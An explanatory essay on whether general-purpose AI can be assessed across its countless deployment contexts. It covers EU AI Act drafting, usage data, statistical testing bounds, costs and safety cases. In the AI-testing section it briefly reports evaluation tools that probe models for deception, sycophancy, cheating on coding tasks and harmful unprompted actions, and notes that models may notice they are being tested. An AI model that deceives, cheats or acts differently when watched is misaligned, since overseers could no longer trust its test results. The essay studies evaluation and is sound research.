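# Assessing general-purpose AI when its uses are too many to examine one by one

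## The argument from too many uses

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and firms can build it into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One such model can draft a letter, translate a contract, write software or summarise a patient's file, though its maker did not design it for any of these jobs in particular. The European Union's AI Act defines these models by the same features. In the definition, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers on the law, the model "displays significant generality" and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications.

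A deployment context is the combination of task, users, setting and connected tools in which someone uses a general-purpose model. Small changes in context can greatly change how much harm a bad output does. In a white paper on a 2022 draft of the AI Act, OpenAI said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to determine whether someone was eligible for a job. It might support a customer who used GPT-3 to suggest wording for a job advertisement, which a person would then review. Both uses are in hiring and involve the same model, but a wrong judgment about eligibility can deprive an applicant of a livelihood, while an editor can fix a badly worded advertisement in a minute.

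Several organisations usually stand between a model and the people it affects. The developer, which EU law calls the provider of the model, trains and releases it. Another firm may then adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset), and sell the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, add the recipient, who receives the system's output without using the system, such as a patient who gets an AI-written letter. (Their terms differ slightly from the usual ones, since they call the firm that does the fine-tuning the "deployer" and the hospital a "professional user".) "Upstream" refers to the stage where the developer makes and releases the model, and "downstream"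 to everything that others build on it and do with it afterwards.

### Products that have a purpose

Under European product-safety law, assessors evaluate a product for its intended purpose, the use its maker specifies. The maker of a blood-pressure monitor states what the device measures and on whom, so the assessor knows which patients to recruit, how large an error is tolerable, and what the instructions must warn about.

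Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace how the European Commission carried this idea over to AI. They point to the AI scandals of the late 2010s, which concerned statistical tools with one job each, such as COMPAS, a program that scored how likely a criminal defendant in the United States was to reoffend. A purpose-based assessment suits a tool like that because an assessor can name the decision, the people it affects and the error that would cause harm. The method was much less useful for GPT-3, which had no intended purpose and came out ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

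An assessor could respond by listing every purpose that the model might serve and assessing each of them. The argument from too many uses begins with the claim that nobody can do this:

1. People can put a general-purpose model to work in more deployment contexts than anyone could assess one by one.
2. A context that nobody has assessed can still do serious harm.
3. The same model is at work in all of these contexts.
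4. Therefore the developer must secure the model's safety upstream, before release.

The argument is appealing because it could save work. If a model tends to reproduce private phone numbers from its training data, it may do so in both a bank and a school, and one fix by the developer would work for both. But the conclusion does not follow without two further premises, both empirical.

One gap in the argument is the step from "not all contexts can be assessed" to "not enough contexts can be assessed". An accountant who audits a large company does not read every invoice. Let *h*ᵢ be the expected harm from context *i* if nobody assesses it, and suppose that assessment leads to a remedy. The remaining harm is then the sum of *h*ᵢ over the contexts that the assessors skipped. The number of contexts alone does not determine how large this sum is. It can be small even when the assessors skipped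 nearly all contexts, provided that most of the harm is concentrated in a few kinds of context and the assessors can identify them. If the harm is instead spread thinly over a very large number of contexts, or occurs where nobody thought to look, the sum stays large and the argument regains its force.

The argument also lacks evidence that upstream measures work. A flaw in the model can reach every context where the model is used, but that doesn't show that a developer can find the flaw before release, or that the repair survives fine-tuning and new tools. Some harms may not originate in the model at all. If a recruiter stops reading applications because the AI summaries look so fluent, the problem lies at least partly in how the recruiter's office works. The premise that defeats downstream assessment also counts against upstream assessment, because a developer who cannot foresee the contexts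 has to test without knowing them. The exception is harms that look much the same wherever they occur.

The word "must" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. On a strong reading, securing the model replaces assessing its uses. On a weak reading, developers have to do something as well, whatever deployers do. Most people who have argued from the breadth of uses, including those who want heavy duties on developers, defend the weak reading, which needs much less evidence.

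### How the argument entered EU law

The argument took legal form during the drafting of the AI Act, which began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), published on 21 April. The proposal classed AI systems as high-risk based on their intended use, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, and placed heavy requirements on those systems. A system whose maker had no particular use in mind was not classed as high-risk, and a firm that later adapted it for a high-risk use would have taken on all the duties of a provider.

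Governments noticed the problem within months. Slovenia then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, and its progress report of 22 November 2021 (the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021)) described the problem from the developer's side. When somebody else builds general-purpose AI into another system, the original provider has little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law. Slovenia proposed an exemption in a new Article 52a. The accompanying recital, or explanatory paragraph, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, held that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Since nobody could state what such a system was for, selling or using one would trigger no obligations.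 Whoever gave the system a purpose that the law covered, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the duties.

France held the presidency next and drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Its text of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. Any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to meet requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, instructions for use, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The decisive change was that references to the intended purpose in these requirements now meant the system's *possible use* in high-risk areas, so a developer had to assess everything its customers might do there. France left out the separate article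 on human oversight, which makes sense, since it is hard to design supervision for a workplace one has never seen. It also exempted small and medium-sized firms.

Article 4c exempted providers from the duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The exemption therefore depended on what a provider could foresee. OpenAI believed that it would qualify because it already restricted risky uses, but it feared that the misuse condition would bring all its general-purpose systems under the duties by default. It also warned that the clause could lead providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks", since a company that never studies misuse has no reason to suspect any. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers who exclude high-risk uses, periodically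 assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Commentators outside the companies disagreed about the clause. Hacker and colleagues thought that no provider of a truly versatile model could invoke it honestly, since the provider would know that somebody was likely to use the model for at least one high-risk purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, expected that providers would be able to rely on the clause, leaving them with incentives for safety "potentially close to zero". Hacker and colleagues seem to be right about the wording, because the misuse condition describes practically every developer of a popular chatbot. But an authority would have had to prove what a provider had reason to believe, and until it did, a simple disclaimer might have protected the provider for years.

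The Council of the EU adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. According to its press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, though not directly. The Commission would first consult, study the likely impact and specify in a later legal act how to apply them. The position kept the French principle but left nearly all of its content to be decided later.

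The European Parliament took a different approach in June 2023. Its Article 28b placed duties on large pre-trained models, which it called foundation models, before anyone had built them into a system. A presidency note of 28 November 2023 (the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023)) merged the two positions into a separate title on general-purpose models. Developers of all such models would evaluate them with standardised protocols, document them and give downstream firms the information they needed for their own compliance. Models with "systemic risk" would attract further duties. The draft used two numerical markers to help identify them: more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Neither marker depends on what the model is used for. The note still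 kept a rule about high-risk uses for general-purpose *systems*, the products into which a model is built.

A late edit in the *GPAI Compromise proposal* of 6 December 2023 added the words "displays significant generality" to the definition of a general-purpose model. Hacker and colleagues had asked for a test of this kind in April, arguing that the Council's earlier definition would cover any simple image or speech recogniser.

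The finished Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. *Recital 97* distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems "to enable legal certainty". Developers must now provide documentation for general-purpose models, and also assess the risks of the most capable ones, however the models are used. The high-risk rules still depend on how a system is used. (The Council of the EU (2026) cited delays in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems as part of the background to amendments that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026.) The legislators therefore adopted the weak reading of the argument, giving developers duties of their own without releasing anyone downstream from theirs.

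### One premise, opposite conclusions

Hacker and colleagues accept that general-purpose AI has too many uses to examine one by one, and they conclude that the law should concentrate on deployed applications. They object to the duty to run a risk management system for all possible high-risk uses. To comply, the developer of a model like ChatGPT would have to analyse the risks to health, safety and every fundamental right in every high-risk application that the Act lists, and test performance and security for each. They call this "hardly feasible", and not only because of the work involved. The analysis would be entirely hypothetical, because the right safeguard often depends on details of a deployment that does not exist yet. Many of the imagined uses will never exist, for lack of a market or political support, and they call the work on those "much ado about nothing". They also expected that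 only the richest companies could afford to comply, so the rule would entrench those companies.

They also criticized a proposal, which the press reported in February 2023, to classify generative AI in general as high-risk. In their counterexample, busy parents use ChatGPT and an image generator to make a birthday invitation for their five-year-old and send it after only a glance. Under the reported rule, both models would have counted as high-risk systems, even though the worst outcome here is an embarrassed child.

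This is a strong case against the upstream duty to foresee, but not against other upstream duties. Hacker and colleagues themselves would still apply non-discrimination rules to developers, to reduce bias at its source in the training data. A developer can check how it collected its data without knowing who will use the model.

Helberger and Diakopoulos also start from the breadth of uses, and they want developers to act early. Under the Act's original scheme, obligations might apply to a general-purpose system only once a professional user had put it to a high-risk use. They write that this is "too late" for society and for fundamental rights, because by then any bias, privacy violation or unlawfully used content in the model has spread to countless applications. They think that putting every generative model in the high-risk class would risk over-regulation, so they propose a separate "general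 risk" category with duties suited to it. Because they regard the risks as impossible to predict, they would add regular monitoring modelled on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to keep looking for harmful effects of their own systems. Although they rely heavily on the premise that the uses are too many to examine, they did not trust a check before release to be enough.

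Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) made the argument most forcefully in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a policy brief published in April 2023 that served as an open letter. According to the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation whose staff helped lead the work, more than 50 institutions and individuals signed it. The signatories concede that no single body may be able to imagine all the uses and rate the risk of each, and they say this is why the models should be regulated too. They point to hateful output against minorities, narrow or biased worldviews that a model absorbs from its data, and the reproduction of private information such as addresses and medical documents. They write that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI [general-purpose AI] model itself".

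That "only" is too strong, because a deployer can filter outputs or decline to use the model for a sensitive task. The brief is more convincing on access. The developer can inspect the training data and find the gaps in its own evaluations, while downstream firms mostly cannot. Mehtab Khan, who co-wrote the brief, gave an example to Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. If lawmakers worried about a model that lets anyone imitate musicians without paying them, they would have to examine how the company collected its data, how much of it was under copyright and on what licence terms. The finished application would reveal little of this. The signatories also objected to the escape clause in Article 4c, which they compared to privacy notices that nobody reads.

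In 2024, the UK government used a version of the same premise to argue that highly capable models might need rules of their own.

### The industry's objection

Software companies drew a third conclusion, that the Act should leave out general-purpose AI. On 27 September 2022 the trade group BSA (2022) and nine other associations urged the EU institutions to reject the French articles. They argued that the law was supposed to regulate risky situations and would now regulate "a whole technology regardless of its risk classification" (quoted in Tech Monitor). They predicted that this would damage open-source development and slow the adoption of AI.

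Their example was a developer who builds a tool to extract the relevant facts from documents, from university transcripts to government forms. Customers then adapt the tool. Under the French text, the developer would have to assess in advance the risks across many sectors and future uses, then continuously monitor the tool as customers used it. That monitoring might itself conflict with data-protection law. Matteo Quattrocchi, BSA's policy director, wanted each obligation to go to whoever was best placed to deal with the problem.

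The associations spoke for companies that would have borne the cost. Their example, like the criticism from Hacker and colleagues, counts against a duty to foresee uses, but not against duties that require no foresight, such as documenting what went into the tool. Adam Leon Smith, who represented British industry in the EU's work on AI standards, told Tech Monitor that a component may be more dangerous when somebody uses it in a way its developers did not envisage. If he is right, not knowing the eventual use is a poor reason to exempt a developer. He also thought the burden was slight, because developers could use the escape clause by adding a line or two to the instructions. Industry groups continued to raise the objection after the French text. In autumn 2023 another coalition, made up of 15 industry associations and led by CCIA Europe, asked for rules on high-risk applications only and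 none on the underlying technology.

### Who knows what

The 2023 brief calls for firm duties on developers, but its signatories are also among the sharper critics of testing models in isolation, so they fit neither the camp that trusts tests of the model nor the camp that trusts scrutiny of its uses. They warn against writing narrow benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a score) into law, because companies would turn them into a box-ticking exercise. A facial recognition system can score well overall and do much worse on minorities. For newer kinds of model, they found hardly any agreed methods of evaluation in 2023. Even a proper test of bias, they write, "will differ by local and national context and application". This is in tension with their claim that certain harms can only be addressed in the model, since by their own account nobody could confirm a fix without checking it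 in each context. But it also clarifies that they want developers to take responsibility for data and design, open to outside scrutiny, and would not be satisfied with a safety certificate based on a battery of tests.

Hacker and colleagues describe a regulatory dilemma. Rules that apply only to developers demand too much analysis of uses that may never occur, while rules that apply only to deployers and users burden people who lack the insight or the money to comply. They propose requiring these parties to cooperate. Developers would have to share the information that downstream firms need, with court-backed protection for trade secrets. The parties could divide the work among themselves, but an injured person could hold any of them liable, as European data-protection law already allows with joint controllers of personal data.

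The Mozilla Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) illustrates this dilemma with a hypothetical case. Company A asks job applicants for writing samples and wants AI to summarise them for its recruiters. It rents a general-purpose language model from company B over the internet and fine-tunes it on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. The Act treats this as a high-risk use. If the law makes A responsible for everything, A has to document training data it has never seen and an architecture that B may regard as a trade secret. Making B responsible for everything instead would require it to test accuracy and arrange human oversight for a hiring process it does not know about, on a model that A has since altered with its own data.

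Mozilla would divide the duties according to what each party knows. B would meet every requirement it can from its own position, undergo a formal assessment and pass on the information that A lacks. A would arrange human oversight of the system throughout the recruitment and test it under real or nearly real conditions. In principle, this gives each task to the party that knows what the task involves. But it also requires a company whose business may have nothing to do with AI to run a competent test, and requires the same of every other company that rents the model. Hacker and colleagues had the same worry about their own proposal, because downstream firms may be much smaller and less technically sophisticated than the developer.

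## How many contexts there are and what assessing them would cost

Whether there are too many deployment contexts to assess depends on how many there are and how much each assessment costs. The number varies with what counts as a single context, and the cost with whether an assessment is a batch of automated tests or months of observation in a working hospital.

### What to count

The simplest unit to count is the task. Researchers usually take their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do at work. The count depends on the level of detail chosen, because O*NET groups its thousands of specific tasks into 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones. Counting kinds of output gives a smaller number still. Anthropic sorts what people take away from conversations with its AI model, Claude, into more than 30 categories, such as explanations,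 reports and recipes.

The same task can be safe for one person and risky for another. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to check a contract will probably notice a bad answer, but a sales manager who makes the same request may not. OpenAI matched work messages from ChatGPT Business accounts to activities in O*NET, then checked whether each activity belonged to the sender's own occupation. Almost 17% of more than 800,000 messages involved tasks from another occupation, TechInformed reported, and the share rose above 40% when the researchers excluded generic work like writing and scheduling. Experience with the tool matters too. Anthropic (2026) compared users within the same narrowly defined tasks and found that those who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 3 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude.

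One could instead count products, as product-safety law does, or organisations. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If that is typical, two insurers can use the same model for the same task and still differ in who checks the output. A study of one may therefore reveal little about the other, and nobody knows how many such arrangements exist.

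A deployment context includes more than the task, so the number of contexts is the number of tasks multiplied by other counts. The best data are on the number of tasks.

### What the usage data show

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had Claude classify anonymised conversations from November 2025. They found over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and the most common, fixing errors in software, made up 6%. The top ten tasks made up a larger share, 32%, of traffic on the programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own products.

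These figures can support either side of the argument. An assessor who examined ten tasks would have covered almost a quarter of the conversations on Claude.ai, but the rest were spread over roughly 3,000 other tasks, each averaging about one conversation in 4,000.

By February 2026 the top ten tasks had fallen to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, while the API figure was 33%, according to Anthropic. Part of the fall came from programmers moving from the website to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic runs through the API. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks, so its design can change how concentrated use appears to be. Personal conversations had also grown from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework had shrunk, partly because of holidays in some countries.

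Almost all the tasks in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. This is the best evidence that the list of tasks is close to complete, and a team of assessors could work through a few thousand entries. However, the classifier can only match uses to tasks in O*NET, so it records a new use under an existing task. The stakes can also change without any new tasks being added to the list, because an existing use can grow. Between November and February, the share of API traffic that went to automated trading, including proposals for specific investments, at least doubled.

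ChatGPT has many more users, and its data are coarser. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The sample contained 1.5 million conversations from a service that had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. An assessor could not write one test plan for all of "practical guidance", which could cover both a workout plan and advice on whether a chest pain can wait until Monday.

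Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. This affects how assessment is divided between upstream and downstream. When somebody at home asks ChatGPT about a rash, no hospital or employer is involved to assess the use, so only OpenAI or a public authority could do it.

The mix of uses also changes quickly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after the release of a new image generator in April 2026, messages that involved making or analysing media grew to 7.8% of the total, and to more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. It put the number of ChatGPT users at more than a billion in August 2026, so if one user in a thousand relies on ChatGPT for some purpose, that is more than a million people.

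### What the logs leave out

Company logs cover only part of the use of general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but only from free and paid individual plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical uses, where a model is most likely to screen job applicants or process insurance claims. Anthropic's API figures include only traffic that customers send to Anthropic directly.

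These two companies' logs also don't cover other developers' models. Some of those models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run the model on their own computers, so no company has a complete log of how they are used. The unrecorded uses may also differ from the recorded ones, since people who want to avoid a company's monitoring have a good reason to choose an open-weight model.

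Short samples, such as the single week of February data, also miss seasonal uses. When Anthropic later began sampling every day, it found that US requests about taxes were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because so much of the work now consists of long tasks that Claude does by itself.

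The biggest limitation of a log is that it records how often people do something, not how much harm could follow. A context that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations may account for a large part of the expected harm. A log also does not show what people do with the output after it leaves the system.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times in one context and it never fails. The true failure rate *p* need not be zero, since the tester may have been lucky. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

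(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, companies use 3/*n* as the upper limit on its frequency. The rule also applies to subgroups such as the elderly, but each subgroup then needs enough patients of its own. A trial with 3,000 patients and no case of liver damage gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000. If only 300 of the patients were over 75, the limit for that age group is 1 in 100.

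Deployment contexts are like these subgroups. If a tester runs 3,000 trials spread evenly over 100 contexts and sees no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but with only 30 trials per context, the rate in any single one could still be about 10%. The *AM-Bench* (2026) test suite, which measures whether AI agents take harmful actions of their own accord, has the same limitation. It collects 25 responses to each of 35 scenarios, or 875 per model. A model that never failed would have an average failure rate below about 0.35%, but its rate in any one scenario could still be as high as 11%. This design is reasonable for comparing models but would be a weak basis for approving one for a particular job.

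Some jobs require failure rates so low that no feasible number of trials could confirm them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement typical of aircraft control, that the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for one failure to 114 years.

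Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by finding and repairing one bug after another, plotting how fast the failure rate fell, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real experiment. In one program, the projected failure rate reached the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

By the paper's own arithmetic, an AI model that answers questions is usually easier to assess than an autopilot. An autopilot processes ten or more inputs a second, so even a minute risk per input soon adds up. For a system that receives one input a month, a tester who needs a tenth of a second per trial could verify the same one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days. The number of trials needed depends on the number of real uses. Suppose people will use the model *N* times in some context, and it completes *n* trials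 without a failure. The tester can show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures over those uses is below one if 3*N*/*n* is below one, which requires more than three failure-free trials for every real use. That is feasible for a clinic with 1,000 uses a year, but hardly for a service with a hundred million. Nobody would demand this much testing to rule out clumsy wording, but it is not absurd to demand it for advice that could kill someone.

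All these trials are evidence about one version of the model. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the same problem with a program meant to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which the reactor's operator had offered to test. The program had to fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000, a modest target because the reactor had a simpler backup system. Establishing this with 99% confidence would take 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the program failed, engineers would have to repair it, and one proposal was to treat the repaired program as completely new and make it pass the same test again.

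Littlewood and Wright show that this seemingly strict rule can be too lenient, because any program, however bad, will eventually pass if its makers can keep trying. An early failure is evidence of poor quality, and by their calculation a failure on the 1,000th emergency should raise the requirement for the next test to 5,635 runs without a failure. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it might be.

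The developer of an AI model is in a worse position, because a new version usually comes from further training, which can change behaviour unrelated to what the developer meant to improve. An assessor may carry over some confidence from the old version, but has to judge how much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so an assessor who restarted the count with each version would have had three months to finish.

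### A worked example

These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, though the number of tasks is close to the number on Claude.ai. With 3,000 tasks, three groups of users (say professionals, lay adults and children) and five languages, there are 45,000 contexts. If a tester wants to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 in each context, each needs 3,000 trials without a failure, or 135 million in total.

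| Assessment of all 45,000 contexts | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cheap automated trials in each | 5 cents per trial | $6.75 million |
| 3,000 expensive trials in each | $5 per trial | $675 million |
| One field study in each | $200,000 per study | $9 billion |

Testing an AI on a short exchange might cost five cents if another AI model judges the result. The cost might rise to five dollars if the task is long and has many steps, or if a person spends a few minutes on the result. In the work conversations that Anthropic analysed, building an app took more than three times as much text processing as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took a fifth as much. Simulating the user adds to the cost. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, and an automated tester would have to play the human side of all of them.

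The example leaves out settings and connected tools. Four sets of tools would give 180,000 contexts and quadruple every total. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would multiply the cost of the trials by ten.

When so many contexts are tested at once, some will pass by luck. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so if the model's failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 in every context, about 2,200 of the 45,000 contexts would still show no failures. To be 95% sure that no such context passes, the tester needs about 13,700 trials per context, which would cost $31 million in total at 5 cents per trial. A good model can also fail the test. In a context where it fails once in 10,000 uses, a tenth of the allowed rate, there is still a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

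Even so, a large developer could afford the cheap automated tests, including the stricter $31 million version. The premise that nobody can assess all the contexts is therefore doubtful if a context is a combination of task, user group and language and an assessment is an automated test. The premise is clearly true for field studies. One round for one version of the model would cost $9 billion and require 45,000 research teams and as many schools, clinics and offices willing to host them. With three months between versions, many studies would end after the model they examined had been replaced.

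A field study can reveal things that an automated test of the model cannot, such as that recruiters have stopped reading applications. Whether good test results carry over to real use is a separate empirical question.

### Contexts that resemble one another

One reply is that the 45,000 contexts have so much in common that nobody needs to assess each one separately. Suppose that a change of language or user group shifts the failure rate by the same amount in every task. Then the assessor has to estimate only 3,006 quantities: one baseline, 2,999 differences between tasks, two between user groups and four between languages. With one field study for each quantity, the cost falls from $9 billion to about $600 million. If one study could also represent all the tasks within an intermediate activity of O*NET, 332 studies would be enough and would cost $66 million.

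The reactor's operator grouped possible emergencies in this way, into scenarios such as a broken pipe with loss of coolant, and then varied details like the size and position of the break. Everyone involved accepted that the simulator produced emergencies in realistic proportions and that it was always possible to tell whether the program had responded correctly. Neither assumption holds for a general-purpose model, though both may be approximately true for a narrow family of its uses.

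The savings depend on an assumption about how the contexts resemble one another, and someone has to check it. Butler and Finelli discuss a similar assumption about software. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of a safety program and using whichever output most versions agreed on. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two of three versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute such an assumption where failures are common, but can never confirm it where failures are extremely rare.

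The same difficulty applies to shared structure among contexts. With a moderate number of trials, an assessor can check that a model's everyday mistakes in Polish resemble its mistakes in English. The rare and dangerous failures may come from a particular combination, such as a question about a dose, from a lay user, in a language in which the model confuses the names of two drugs. An additive model would predict nothing unusual there. For frequent failures, then, shared structure makes assessment much cheaper. For rare and severe ones the assessor needs some further reason to expect similarity, such as knowing what causes the failure. (Statistical forecasts of rare failures from small samples have to extrapolate as well.)

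### Letting AI run the tests

Another reply is that AI can now do much of the testing. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate. An "auditor" model then simulates the setting and talks with the model under test over many turns, a "judge" model scores the transcript, and people review the worst cases. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such instructions, looking for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and some measures to make it harder for models to notice they are being tested.

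A related tool starts from a single behaviour specified by the researcher. It invents scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) applied this to four behaviours in 16 models and found that the scores correlated strongly with their own hand-made labels.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. By the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the set had grown to 362 scenarios, and three models from different companies scored each transcript, according to an overview of *Petri*. That is less than a hundredth of the 45,000 contexts in the example, and the scenarios differ mainly in the misbehaviour they look for rather than in the user's occupation, language or experience. But the method would allow a developer to generate scenarios for each context.

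*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 24 models partly on scenarios from Petri and Bloom, but humans still reviewed every machine-made scenario for realism, difficulty and relevance before it went into the test. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing one scenario for each of 45,000 contexts would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of work for one person, which a developer could easily afford.

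The reliability of the judge is a bigger problem. To check the AI judge in *AM-Bench*, a human expert scored 105 responses without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.79 on whether the model had misbehaved and 0.68 on the assessment of its reasoning. The judge often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an AI auditor searched for faults in BIXBench, a benchmark for AI agents, and three AI judges compared its findings with 24 faults already known to experts. Depending on the judge, the auditor had identified 17 to 20 of the faults exactly, and 23 or 24 at least in part. Any two judges agreed on 79% to 88% of the comparisons.

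Agreement at this level is good enough to rank models or find suspicious transcripts, but much less adequate for proving that failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, it raises about 30 false alarms in 3,000 trials, while a model that just meets the target of 1 in 1,000 produces only three real failures. Over all 45,000 contexts, there would be about 1.35 million false alarms. If a person checks each of them for $5, the review costs $6.75 million, as much as all the cheap trials together.

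Missed failures are easier to deal with if they occur at random. A judge that overlooks one failure in five weakens the bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800, and the tester can make up for it with 750 extra trials per context. If the judge always overlooks the same kind of failure, more trials do not help. This could easily happen when the judge and the tested model learned from much the same text and share a misconception. Using scorers from three companies offers some protection, but the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were also written separately, and some still failed on the same inputs. A small human check cannot rule the problem out either. Even perfect agreement on 105 responses would be consistent with a disagreement rate of almost 3%, nearly thirty times the failure rate the test is supposed to detect.

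Realistic tests also require material that the developer may not have. Anthropic measured how often an AI judge mistook a simulated transcript for a real one. In coding scenarios that tempted the model to cheat, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% once the auditor had the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Anthropic could supply this material itself for coding, but for hospitals, banks and schools it would have to ask the deployers, many of whom would hesitate to hand over internal systems and records for a test.

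## Securing safety at the model before release

Deployers would have less to test if developers removed some dangers before release. The expected harm from a context, *h*ᵢ, depends partly on what the model can do, such as break into computers. If the model lacks that ability, this part of *h*ᵢ is zero in every context, however many there are. A developer who cannot show that the model lacks a dangerous ability can still leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, or restrict how people use it on the developer's own service. These measures cover different sets of contexts, and most weaken or fail once somebody else modifies the model or runs it independently.

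### Showing that the model is incapable

An inability argument concludes that a model is safe in some respect in every context because it cannot do the harmful thing at all. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, sets a demanding standard. The model must be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it and lifted every restriction. To show this, the developer has to establish six things:

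1. A red team, whose members play the attackers, has listed the ways in which users or the AI itself could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
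4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during the period of use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the users and AI systems it stands in for.

A proxy task for an attack on a power company might be to write code that exploits a publicly known software flaw. If the model can't do that even after practice, it presumably can't take over the company's network. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a template for this kind of argument about cyberattacks.

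The argument saves a great deal of work because the red team lists the routes to a few terrible outcomes instead of all the model's uses, which would make a much longer list. A bank and a school that use the model then don't need separate checks for those outcomes. But the argument still relies on foresight, since the red team won't design a proxy task for a route it overlooks.

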